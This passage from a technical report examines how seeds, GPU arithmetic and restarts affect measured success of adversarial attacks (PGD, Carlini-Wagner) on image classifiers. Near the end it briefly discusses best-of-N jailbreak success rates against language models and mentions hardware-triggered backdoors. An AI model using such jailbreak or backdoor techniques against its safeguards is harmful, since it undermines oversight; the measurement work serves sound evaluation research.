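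Suppose that in the long run 70% of predictions for some image agree. With 100 predictions, the measured agreement has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the classifier rejects images with measured agreement below 65%, it will reject this one about 12% of the time. This variation is separate from attack-run variance, because it remains even if the researcher saves the adversarial images and never reruns the attack. Researchers can measure it by scoring the same saved images several times.

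## Same seed, different result: experiments on GPU arithmetic

A fixed seed makes a program draw the same random numbers every time, but calculations with those numbers can still give slightly different results, usually starting in the last digit of a sum. Much attack code runs on the software library PyTorch, whose documentation warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds.

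### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that the result depends on how the numbers are grouped.

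*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a 32-bit sum. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives the stored value closest to 0.2. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, and then −0.1, gives the next stored value up, about 0.000000015 higher. Rounding can magnify such a difference. With 10.02, 13.162813 (shortened here) and 0.2, the two orders give 32-bit sums that differ only in the last digits, but these round to 23.391 and 23.375 in 16 bits.

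A GPU adds numbers with thousands of threads at once. In some operations, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility*, ran one parallel sum ten times on a CPU without fixing the order. They got five different answers, which agreed to 15 digits. With the order fixed, all ten answers were identical. On two NVIDIA GPUs, a large sum took between 0.2% and 7.8% longer with the order fixed, depending on the GPU and the method.

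The order of addition can also change because GPU libraries have several kernels, or small GPU programs, for the same operation, and each splits the sum differently. The library chooses one based on the batch size and GPU model. Some software times several candidates and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated such a timing search on the same GPU. For one of nine matrix shapes, the second search selected a different kernel because the candidates were almost equally fast.

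### How a last-digit difference could grow during an attack

What follows is reasoning from the algorithms, since nobody appears to have measured it in PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

Suppose at some step of an $L_\infty$ PGD attack, the gradient for one pixel is almost zero. Rounding makes it +0.000000001 in one run and −0.000000001 in another. PGD uses only the sign, so with a step size of 2/255 the pixel moves up two levels in the first run and down two in the second. The two images are now four levels apart at that pixel, half of an 8/255 budget. At the next step, the two runs compute gradients for different images, so all the gradient values may differ a little, and others that are close to zero can change sign.

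We can roughly estimate how often this would happen by assuming that gradient values are normally distributed around zero and that rounding shifts each by a millionth of the standard deviation. The chance of any one sign flipping is then about 0.4 in a million. A 40-step attack on a CIFAR-10 image uses 122,880 signs, so about one image in 20 would have at least one flip. An ImageNet image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so about nine in ten such images would have at least one flip.

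Cooper and colleagues measured something similar in language models. A model's choice of the next word flips when the gap between the two highest scores is smaller than the numerical shift. For small gaps, the share of choices at risk was roughly proportional to the size of the shift. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise therefore reduces flips to about a tenth as many, but doesn't guarantee that it eliminates them.

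A small difference between runs can also disappear if later gradients push the pixel the same way in both until it reaches the same limit. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that when PGD cannot break an image, it often cycles through the same points because the projection keeps pushing it back. After that, further steps do not change the outcome, although two runs could end up in different cycles. $L_2$ PGD is also less sensitive to small differences because it follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, so a near-zero gradient value barely moves the pixel.

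In Carlini-Wagner, the first step of Adam behaves much like a sign. Adam moves each variable by

$$\eta \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + 10^{-8}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. After Adam's standard correction for a short history, $m$ equals the gradient at the first step and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradients of +0.0000001 and −0.0000001 produce steps of about +0.009 and −0.009. For a mid-grey pixel, that puts the two runs about 2.3 levels apart. Later steps average over many gradients, so a single sign change then matters less. But Carlini's program clears the averages before each search round, so every round begins with another sensitive step.

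The binary search for $c$ adds a yes-or-no decision to each round. Suppose the search has narrowed $c$ to between 0.4 and 0.8, and tries 0.6. In one run the target's logit ends up barely above the others, so the round succeeds and the program tries 0.5 next. In the other run it ends up barely below, and the program tries 0.7. If the smallest value that works is close to 0.6, both searches will close in on it from opposite sides, and the final distances should be similar even though the images may differ. If no single threshold in $c$ separates failure from success, the distances could differ more.

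### Experiments that changed only the arithmetic

Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024) tested the PyTorch operations that the documentation lists as non-deterministic. Across 10,000 runs on an H100 GPU, they saw variation in nine of them. The largest average relative differences were between 0.5 and 5 parts per million. Three of the nine were transposed convolutions. At each step, an attack on an image classifier has to compute the gradient of convolutions with respect to their inputs, and this gradient is mathematically a transposed convolution. The results are therefore relevant to attacks, although the experiments did not include any.

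They then trained 1,000 copies of GraphSAGE, a network that classifies items using information about their neighbours, on a set of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. Only one addition operation could vary between runs. After ten passes through the data, no two copies had the same weights, though their losses were similar. When training and inference were both deterministic, all outputs were identical. Non-deterministic inference alone changed 12% of output values, and non-deterministic training and inference together changed 21%, by a few parts per million on average. So retraining a classifier with the same seed can produce a different model to attack.

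In a follow-up, *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tiny changes can alter a classification. They began with a linear classifier that adds up 1,000 products in 64-bit arithmetic, and placed inputs almost exactly on its decision boundary. In 1,000 identical runs, the sum varied by about $\pm 0.9 \times 10^{-9}$. When they tried every possible order of addition in their simplified setup, it varied by about $\pm 3 \times 10^{-9}$. Inputs further than that from the boundary kept the same classification.

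They also tested 100 trained GraphSAGE models on inputs that PGD had altered. Each model classified the inputs 10,000 times with non-deterministic operations. In a separate test, the researchers ran matrix multiplications in the background on the same GPU and searched for a matrix size that would disturb the order enough to cause errors. Finally, they used an optimiser to search directly for the most harmful order. The table gives the average number of correct classifications out of 500.

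| PGD budget | Deterministic | Non-deterministic | Chosen background load | Most harmful order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| 0.1 | 301 | 301 | 292 | 287 |

Ordinary variation left average accuracy unchanged, and accuracy fell only when someone deliberately searched for a harmful order of operations. Shanmugavelu and colleagues put the largest loss at 4.6%, for another attack that looks for inputs near the decision boundary, but their counts for that attack fall from 316 to 303, or 2.6 percentage points. Both figures describe a worst case, not a typical difference between two runs.

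The experiment repeated only the classification, not the attack, so small differences could not build up over many PGD steps. Graph networks also rely heavily on the operations that vary most, which makes them a poor guide to image classifiers. The result for near-boundary inputs may matter more for Carlini-Wagner. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops at images the classifier barely misclassifies, and another GPU could classify a few of those correctly.

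### Batch size and hardware

More recent experiments show that a perfectly repeatable program can still give a different result when the same input is processed as part of a batch. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image models. They produced each image alone and in a batch, with the same prompt and seed. Exact repeats of either procedure gave bit-identical images, but for five of the six models, the batched images differed from the ones produced alone. The sixth, HiDream-O1, gave identical images in two of the three number formats they tried.

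Pixel values changed by less than 0.4 levels on average for FLUX 3 Klein in 16-bit arithmetic, but by up to 55 for Janus-Pro-7B. Janus-Pro builds an image from discrete pieces, one after another, so a single flipped choice affects all the later ones, which may explain the larger change. A flipped gradient sign in PGD similarly affects the later steps.

In a smaller test with Janus-Pro, the other images in a batch of eight did not affect the result as long as the batch size and input length stayed the same. The effect of batch size is therefore separate from early stopping in Torchattacks, which depends on the losses of the other images in the batch. Removing images the classifier already misclassifies before an attack can change the arithmetic for others if it leaves a smaller final batch. Restarting the attack only on images it has not yet broken can do the same.

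Changing the GPU had a similar effect. None of 100 Janus-Pro images matched between an RTX A6000 and an RTX 6000 Ada. Cooper and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in individual matrix multiplications, the main operation in language models. They ran seven multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, and none gave identical results on all three. When two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output values differed, though by at most five parts per million of the output's scale.

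Complete language models using 16-bit arithmetic produced text that differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31% to 100% of test problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, they did so on at most 0.51%. Researchers usually run attacks on image classifiers in 32 bits, so the numerical differences are probably smaller than in the 16-bit experiments. But neither of these 2026 studies computed gradients with respect to an input, as an attack does at every step.

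Cooper and colleagues also describe a false alarm. The template for one language model inserted the current date into each prompt, so when their tests ran past midnight, different GPUs received different prompts. Up to 37.6% of the outputs diverged for that reason alone. A researcher whose supposedly identical attack runs disagree should therefore first check that the inputs were the same.

Software versions can also change results. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public ranking of robust classifiers, reports that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16%, or eight of 5,000 ImageNet images. Each newly misclassified image also lowers robust accuracy, because it counts as broken before the attack starts. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same problem and recalculates all its ImageNet results instead of copying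 the published ones.

### Has anyone repeated an attack with the same seed?

No published study appears to have run PGD or Carlini-Wagner repeatedly with identical seeds and reported how much the results varied. The closest is *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which tested five-step PGD on three image classifiers with and without an NVIDIA patch that makes operations deterministic, and called the results "consistent". The paper also compared its PGD code with an established version on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy matched at all six budgets for a five-step attack and differed by one image for a 20-step attack (45.73% against 45.72%).

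This suggests that arithmetic has little effect on success rates, but the evidence is old and limited. The experiments used a 2019 version of TensorFlow, and five steps leave little time for differences to grow. The experiments also compared accuracy rather than the altered images that a detector scores.

Some anecdotes point the other way. In *Nondeterminism even when setting all seeds, 0 workers, and cudnn.deterministic*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user reports that an attack still varied between runs with shuffling off, the model in evaluation mode and deterministic options on. Without the code, we cannot rule out a bug.

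The 2026 results suggest that exact repeats are likely when the GPU, software and batches stay the same and the model avoids operations whose results vary between runs. Testing this directly would take little compute. A researcher could run the same attack ten times with one seed and ten times with different seeds, then compare the images and detector scores within each group. The first group would show how much variation comes from the arithmetic alone.

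### What deterministic settings fix

PyTorch has a setting that makes it use deterministic versions of operations where they exist, and another that turns off the timing search for the fastest convolution kernel. Together, they remove the main causes of variation in the arithmetic when the GPU, software version and batches stay the same. Deterministic operations can be slower, however. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed one addition operation at 161 microseconds in its deterministic version and 13 microseconds in the ordinary one. Inference with the whole GraphSAGE model took a little under twice as long with deterministic operations as with ordinary ones.

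In deterministic mode, PyTorch stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. A user in the forum thread *Cant have reproducible results with GPU* got this error from the gradient of three-dimensional average pooling. An attack on a model with such a layer needs that gradient, so it could not run in this mode. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also got an unexpected error of this kind, and warn that the documentation may be wrong or incomplete about which operations are deterministic.

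Deterministic settings do not guarantee the same results on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic options, and still got different results. They solved this by calculating in higher precision, rounding after each intermediate step, and recording which way the first GPU had rounded so that the second could round the same way. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of every sum in a language model's linear layers, which made those layers' outputs identical on the three GPUs they tested. Hardware differences can also be a security problem. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes models manipulated so that their predictions depend on the GPU.

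Deterministic settings also don't remove rounding errors that are the same in every run. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how such errors weaken PGD with the cross-entropy loss. For example, if the true label's logit is 20 above the next highest, the label's probability is about two billionths below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the true label's logit becomes zero.

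Yu and colleagues rescaled the logits at each step to reduce this error, and kept the seed at zero throughout. Robust accuracy was between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary cross-entropy on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers, and on the fifteenth it fell from 79.12% to 40.12%. Rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, so rounding may not explain the whole difference. But repeating the original attack on the fifteenth classifier with the same seed could have given 79.12% every time, which would not have revealed that the figure was 39 points too high.

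## What probability theory says about seeds and restarts

A new seed gives PGD new starting points. The attack succeeds on some images from every start, on others from none, and on the rest from only some starts. If we know each image's probability of being successfully attacked from a random start, we can predict how much the success rate should vary between runs and how much restarts should raise it.

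### A success probability for each image

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one attack from a fresh random start makes the classifier mislabel image $i$ within the budget. The classifier and all the attack settings stay fixed, so only the starting point is random. The examples below cover only images that the classifier gets right before the attack.

From a given start, PGD always follows the same path, apart from rounding, so each allowed starting point either leads to an adversarial example or doesn't. As *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out, the success probability $p_i$ is the share of the starting region that leads to one. If the budget contains no adversarial example, $p_i$ is zero.

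That paper used small MNIST networks that are now old, but an exact solver could find the smallest change that fooled them. PGD with a single random start succeeded very often when this change was small, and much less often when it was close to the budget. Images with intermediate success probabilities are therefore probably those whose nearest adversarial example is barely within the budget.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked single MNIST images from 10,000 random starts each and plotted the final losses. If the loss exceeds $-\ln(0.1)$, or about 2.3, the true label has a probability below 10%, so one of the other nine labels must be more likely and the attack has succeeded. The share of starts above this threshold is a slightly low estimate of $p_i$. For some images, the attack exceeded the threshold only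 from a good starting point.

### How much one run should vary

Suppose a run attacks $n$ images once each, and let $S_i$ be 1 if image $i$ breaks and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate $A$ is the average of the $S_i$. Its mean and its attack-run variance are

$$\mathrm{E}[A] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

Each $S_i$ is like a biased coin flip, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variances of independent flips add, and dividing the total by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The variance formula therefore requires the outcomes on different images to be independent, but the formula for the mean holds even if they aren't.

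Suppose an attack always breaks 400 of 1,000 images, never breaks another 400, and breaks each of the remaining 200 independently with probability 0.3. On average, a run breaks $400 + 200 \times 0.3 = 460$ images, a success rate of 46.0%. Only the 200 uncertain images contribute to the variance of the number broken, which is $200 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42$. The standard deviation is about 6.5 images, or 0.65 percentage points, so the success rates of ten runs would typically range from about 45% to 47%.

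Researchers usually estimate this spread from the success rates of a few runs, which Wang warns can be quite inaccurate. With three runs of the example, the measured standard deviation would fall anywhere between 0.10 and 1.24 points in 95% of cases. Results for individual images give a much better estimate. If image $i$ breaks in $k_i$ of $K$ runs, then

$$\frac{k_i(K-k_i)}{K(K-1)}$$

is an unbiased estimate of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Adding these up over all 1,000 images would usually give a standard deviation between 0.61 and 0.68 points from the same three runs. This method relies on the images being independent, however, whereas the direct comparison of success rates doesn't.

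### What restarts add

The attack fails on image $i$ in all of $R$ restarts with probability $(1-p_i)^R$, so the best-of-R probability is

$$1-(1-p_i)^R.$$

This assumes that each restart draws a new, independent starting point and that $p_i$ stays the same across restarts. It also assumes that the classifier always gives the same output for the same image, an assumption that randomised defences violate. Addepalli and colleagues therefore reused a fixed set of noise vectors when they ran a series of attacks on one image.

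In the example, each of the 200 uncertain images survives ten restarts with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. On average, ten restarts break about 194 of them, which raises the success rate to 59.4%.

| Restarts | Average success rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50.2% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 56.6% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0.23 |
| 20 | 60.0% | 0.04 |

Ten single runs of an attack can all break between 45% and 47% of images even when the attack could reach 60% with more restarts. The spread between runs depends on how many images are uncertain and how uncertain they are. An image that breaks once in a hundred attempts adds very little to the spread, but it will almost certainly break with enough restarts.

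The next table compares the example with three other sets of 1,000 images. All four have an average success rate of 46.0% for a single run.

| Images | Standard deviation of one run (points) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 always break, 540 never do | 0 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 455 always break, 545 break with probability 0.01 | 0.23 | 50.7% | 80.1% |
| 400 always break, 400 never do, 200 break with probability 0.3 | 0.65 | 59.4% | 60.0% |
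| All break with probability 0.46 | 1.58 | 99.8% | 100% |

Results for the second set vary between runs only about a third as much as results for the third set, but 1,000 restarts would break almost all of the second set's images. A small spread between runs is therefore not evidence that an attack is near its limit.

A few failed restarts cannot show that an image is safe. If ten restarts all fail, $p_i$ could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 100 failures the upper limit is about 3%, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of restarts, but it never reaches zero.

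### Why the binomial standard error already includes attack noise

Papers that give a standard error for a success rate $a$ often use the binomial formula, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which gives 1.6 percentage points in the example. This figure already includes both the uncertainty from the choice of images and the attack's noise, so adding the attack's 0.65 points would count that noise twice.

To see why, suppose the 1,000 images are a random sample from a large population with the same mix of probabilities. Draw one image and attack it once. The attack succeeds with overall probability $\bar p = 0.46$, so the outcome has a variance of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, whatever the mix of easy and hard images. By the law of total variance, this figure is the sum of $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, from the images, and $\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$, from the attack:

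$$0.2484 = 0.2064 + 0.0420.$$

If we draw and attack all 1,000 images independently, each term is divided by 1,000. The standard deviation is then 1.58 percentage points in total, 1.44 from the choice of images alone and 0.65 from the attack alone. The binomial formula estimates the total from a single run.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same split for language-model tests. Averaging $K$ runs per image divides only the attack's variance term by $K$. In the example, ten runs per image reduce the standard error from 1.58 to 1.45 points but require 10,000 attacks. Attacking about 1,180 images once each would be just as precise. Repetition helps more when the attack's outcome is uncertain for most images. Miller calculates that if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run removes a third of the total variance.

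Miller also warns against treating repeated results on the same item as independent. Ten runs on 1,000 images give 10,000 outcomes, and putting $n = 10{,}000$ into the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.50 points. That is about a third of the correct figure, because the sample still contains only 1,000 different images. The right method is to average the runs for each image, then calculate the standard error across images.

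Turning off the random start doesn't make the result more certain for new images either. Every $p_i$ becomes 0 or 1, which removes the attack-run variance but makes the $p_i$ vary more across images. If the average success rate stays the same, so does the binomial standard error. Miller describes a similar effect from lowering a language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

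The figure of 0.65 points is right if the question concerns only these 1,000 images, as it does in Wang's comparison. A claim that one detector is better than another normally extends to images outside the test set, so it also has to allow for variation from the choice of images.

### When the formulas fail

The binomial formula can be badly wrong if attack outcomes are correlated across images. A shared random start may cause such correlation. Torchattacks resets the random-number generator each time a program calls its version of APGD, by default to seed 0. If the program passes in one image at a time, every image starts with the same noise pattern. With larger batches, the first image attacked in each batch starts with the same pattern as the first in every other batch.

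If a noise pattern that helps to break one image also tends to help with others, the success rate varies more between seeds. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the outcomes of any two of the example's 200 uncertain images. The variance of the number of broken images is then

$$42\,(1 + 199\rho).$$

A correlation of 0.01 between images raises the standard deviation from 0.65 to 1.12 points, because the small effect adds up over many pairs of images. The real correlation may be close to zero, since a good start for one image need not be good for another.

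With the same default, a program that calls this attack ten times without changing the seed uses the same starting points each time, so best-of-10 is no better than a single attempt. The attack's built-in restart option avoids this by setting the seed once and then drawing new random numbers for each restart.

Batching can also make the outcomes for different images depend on each other. In the Torchattacks version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, early stopping ends the search for a whole batch at once. As an extreme case, suppose the example's images are in ten batches of 100, each with 20 uncertain images that either all break or all survive. The standard deviation across attack runs then rises from 0.65 to 2.9 points. Including the variation from randomly sampling images, the total standard deviation is about 3.3 points, twice what the binomial formula gives.

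Training a detector on the output of one attack run adds variance that more test images cannot remove. Suppose that detectors trained on different runs have a mean TPR of 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points from the choice of training run. If a researcher trains one detector and tests it on 1,000 new adversarial images, the binomial standard error is 1.3 points, but this covers only the uncertainty about that detector. As an estimate of the training method's mean TPR, the result has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and testing on 10,000 images would only reduce it to 2.0. The researcher would have to train more detectors on new attack runs to measure the variance between runs. Testing a detector on the adversarial images it was trained on would also add bias, since it may have memorised them.

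### A typical attempt or a persistent attacker

The mean over runs estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while best-of-R estimates how many images an attacker can break with $R$ attempts at each. Both can be useful, but for security, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. Best-of-R gets closer to that as $R$ grows, though more restarts cannot help with an image on which this attack fails from every start.

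Carlini and colleagues also advise researchers to pick the most successful attack separately for each image. In the example, this gives 59.4% with ten runs, whereas picking the single best of the ten runs for the whole dataset would give about 47% on average. The phrase "the best of ten runs" in a paper could refer to either method.

Some researchers and libraries report the two quantities separately. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports the average success rate over several PGD runs in its main results and, separately, a higher rate with three random starts per input. The *Restarts and Ensembles* tutorial for the SecML-Torch library calculates the success rate of a single run and the rate across several runs as separate metrics. Both are 100% in the tutorial's example because a single run breaks all 20 images.

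Scores for different numbers of restarts cannot be compared. If the example classifier is tested with one start in one paper and ten in another, its robust accuracy is 54.0% in the first and 40.6% in the second, and a reader might mistake it for two classifiers, one much more robust. A single-run average also cannot be converted into a best-of-10 score. In the table of four image sets, the same single-run attack success rate of 46.0% became anything from 46.0% to 99.8% over ten runs.

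Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. An earlier paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. That paper's method generated 392 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the rival generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. The comparison therefore could not show which method was better.

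Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on the same models, from Meta's Llama 2 family. These 2023 models are long out of date, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model. With one response per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings. With 49 responses, it rose as the temperature increased. At higher temperatures many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from almost no chance to a small one. This hardly changed the average but raised the best-of-49 rate. Two image sets with the same single-run average can likewise have different success rates over many restarts.

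Using the same number of attempts makes a comparison fair, but the winner can still depend on that number. In the table of four sets, the third has a higher success rate than the second at ten restarts and a lower one from 31 restarts on. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found this kind of reversal between two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1-mini. One was less successful with a single attempt but had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reports a similar result for PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. One method of choosing starting points was sometimes worse than ordinary random starts on the first attempt but better with more restarts.

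Feng and colleagues model the individual success probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For many attempts, the success rate is then approximately

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,R^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curve and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have success probabilities close to zero, so the rate rises slowly. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken prompts to 40% of what it was. From 100 attempts per prompt, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 points, compared with about 12 for a naive estimate.

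This formula may not work as well for attacks on image classifiers. A beta distribution never gives an input a probability of exactly zero, so it implies that every input breaks eventually. But some images have no adversarial example within a fixed perturbation budget. On one MNIST network, the exact solver from the 2017 paper proved that only 4.38% of test images could be misclassified within the budget, including those that the network got wrong without an attack. PGD had already produced an error rate of 4.11%. A model for PGD would need a separate group of unbreakable images, and a few restarts cannot distinguish these from images that are very hard to break.

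Restarts matter for detectors too, because the attacker needs an image that both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on every attempt, and two detectors each have a TPR of 95%. The first has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt on any image. The second always catches the attack on 95% of images and never on the other 5%. A single run would give the two detectors about the same score, but if the attacker can make ten attempts per image and check which ones escape, the attack defeats the first detector on about 40% of images and the second on only 5%.

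## Restart experiments on classifiers

Several studies have attacked fixed classifiers from many starting points, which shows how many images break from some starts but not others. The results differ widely. Going from 2 to 20 restarts lowered one classifier's robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but 10,000 restarts cut another's from 39% to 5%.

### Similar losses, different perturbations

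In 2017, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. Every run continued until the loss stopped rising. They attacked both an ordinary network and one trained on images altered by PGD (adversarial training). For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

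The perturbations themselves had little in common. Their end points lay about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, which for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is an $L_2$ distance of about 1.42. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. If two runs both move every pixel by the full budget, a 90° angle means that they move only half of the pixels in the same direction.

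Blending two end points produced a weaker attack. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between them, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single-step attack along that gradient could not have found them.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated peaks could exist, but they had found none in 100,000 restarts.

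A narrow cluster of losses usually means that the seed doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. If the cross-entropy loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the true label has a probability above 50%, so the classifier is still right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.3 guarantees an error. Every run therefore has the same outcome if an image's losses all lie below 0.69 or all lie above 2.3. One run can succeed and another fail only when the losses fall on both sides of the point where the label changes.

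### Ten thousand restarts on MNIST

A year later, Mosbach and colleagues found classifiers on which the attack's starting point mattered a great deal. They were testing three defences that Harini Kannan and colleagues had proposed in 2018 and that seemed to need little computation. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated clean images. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version, so it is the only one of the three that requires running an attack during training.

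Mosbach and colleagues attacked 1,000 random MNIST test images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. They began with the usual PGD settings of 40 steps of 2.55. With these settings, a pixel can move at most 102 levels in a range 153 levels wide, so a pixel that starts near one limit cannot reach the other. They then searched for better settings and chose 200 steps of 50, first with one random start and then with 10,000. The table gives robust accuracy, which counts images that the classifier got wrong before the attack as broken.

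| Training method | Usual settings, 1 start | Better settings, 1 start | Better settings, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Logit squeezing's robust accuracy fell by 65.6 points in total, but only about half of that came from restarts. Changing the step size and the number of steps lowered it by 31.6 points, from 70.6% to 39.0%, and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0 points. For the adversarially trained classifier, the better settings accounted for 2.5 points and the restarts for 4.7.

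Repeating the usual attack with new seeds would not have revealed the first part of the drop. If outcomes are independent across 1,000 images, the standard deviation of a single-start success rate across attack runs is at most 1.6 points, so no plausible run with the usual settings would have come out near 39%.

Repeating the better attack a few times might not have revealed the second part either. The images mentioned earlier that broke only from a good starting point came from the classifier with clean logit pairing. If the 340 images that restarts broke under logit squeezing were all similar, with one start in 1,000 succeeding on each, they would add less than 0.1 points to the spread between single-start runs, although 10,000 restarts would break almost all of them.

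The restarts also changed which defence looked better. Adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training appeared to help with one start (93.8% against 92.7%) but to hurt with 10,000 (85.7% against 88.0%). The 2.3-point gap at 10,000 starts is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as coming from separate random samples of images. Each result also comes from a single trained model, so training with another seed might have changed the order again. Still, the reversal shows that a one-point lead is weak evidence that one defence is better when both results come from one start per image.

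On other datasets, better attack settings usually mattered more than restarts. For CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the common one, and compared one start with 100. The robust accuracy of logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 7.0% with better settings, and then to 1.7% with restarts. For adversarial training, it fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.7%. Restarts may have had a smaller effect here partly because there were 100 instead of 10,000, and partly because robust accuracy was already low.

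They also tested a classifier that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Here the attack aimed for a random wrong label. Robust accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with better settings and to 3.6% with 100 restarts. New draws of the target label could in principle explain part of the last drop. But restarts also lowered robust accuracy, from 14.8% to 4.2%, when the attack always aimed for the least likely label. That target involves no random draw, so the starting points alone can have a large effect.

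### Why the two studies differ

Mądry and colleagues studied ordinary and adversarially trained networks, while the largest effects in the later study came from networks trained with logit squeezing or clean logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that these two methods mainly make the attacker's search harder. Adversarial images still exist, but most searches get stuck before reaching one.

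That cannot be the whole explanation, because 10,000 restarts also broke an extra 4.7% of images on the adversarially trained MNIST network. The number of images probably matters. If 4.7% of images have adversarial examples that a single start is likely to miss, a random sample of five has a 79% chance of including none of those images. Mądry and colleagues could easily have seen five narrow clusters on a network where restarts would have broken dozens of images in a test set of 1,000.

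The studies also measured different things. The histograms of Mądry and colleagues show the loss at which a typical run ends, whereas a best-of-10,000 result depends on the most successful run for each image. A change of 0.1 in the loss is hardly visible in a histogram, but it can change the label of an image close to the decision boundary.

### Small spreads on adversarially trained classifiers

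Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give the clearest measurement of attack-run variance from this period in an appendix to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs. They report a variation of around 0.05%, or about five of the 10,000 test images, between runs of the same PGD attack on that model with a budget of 8/255.

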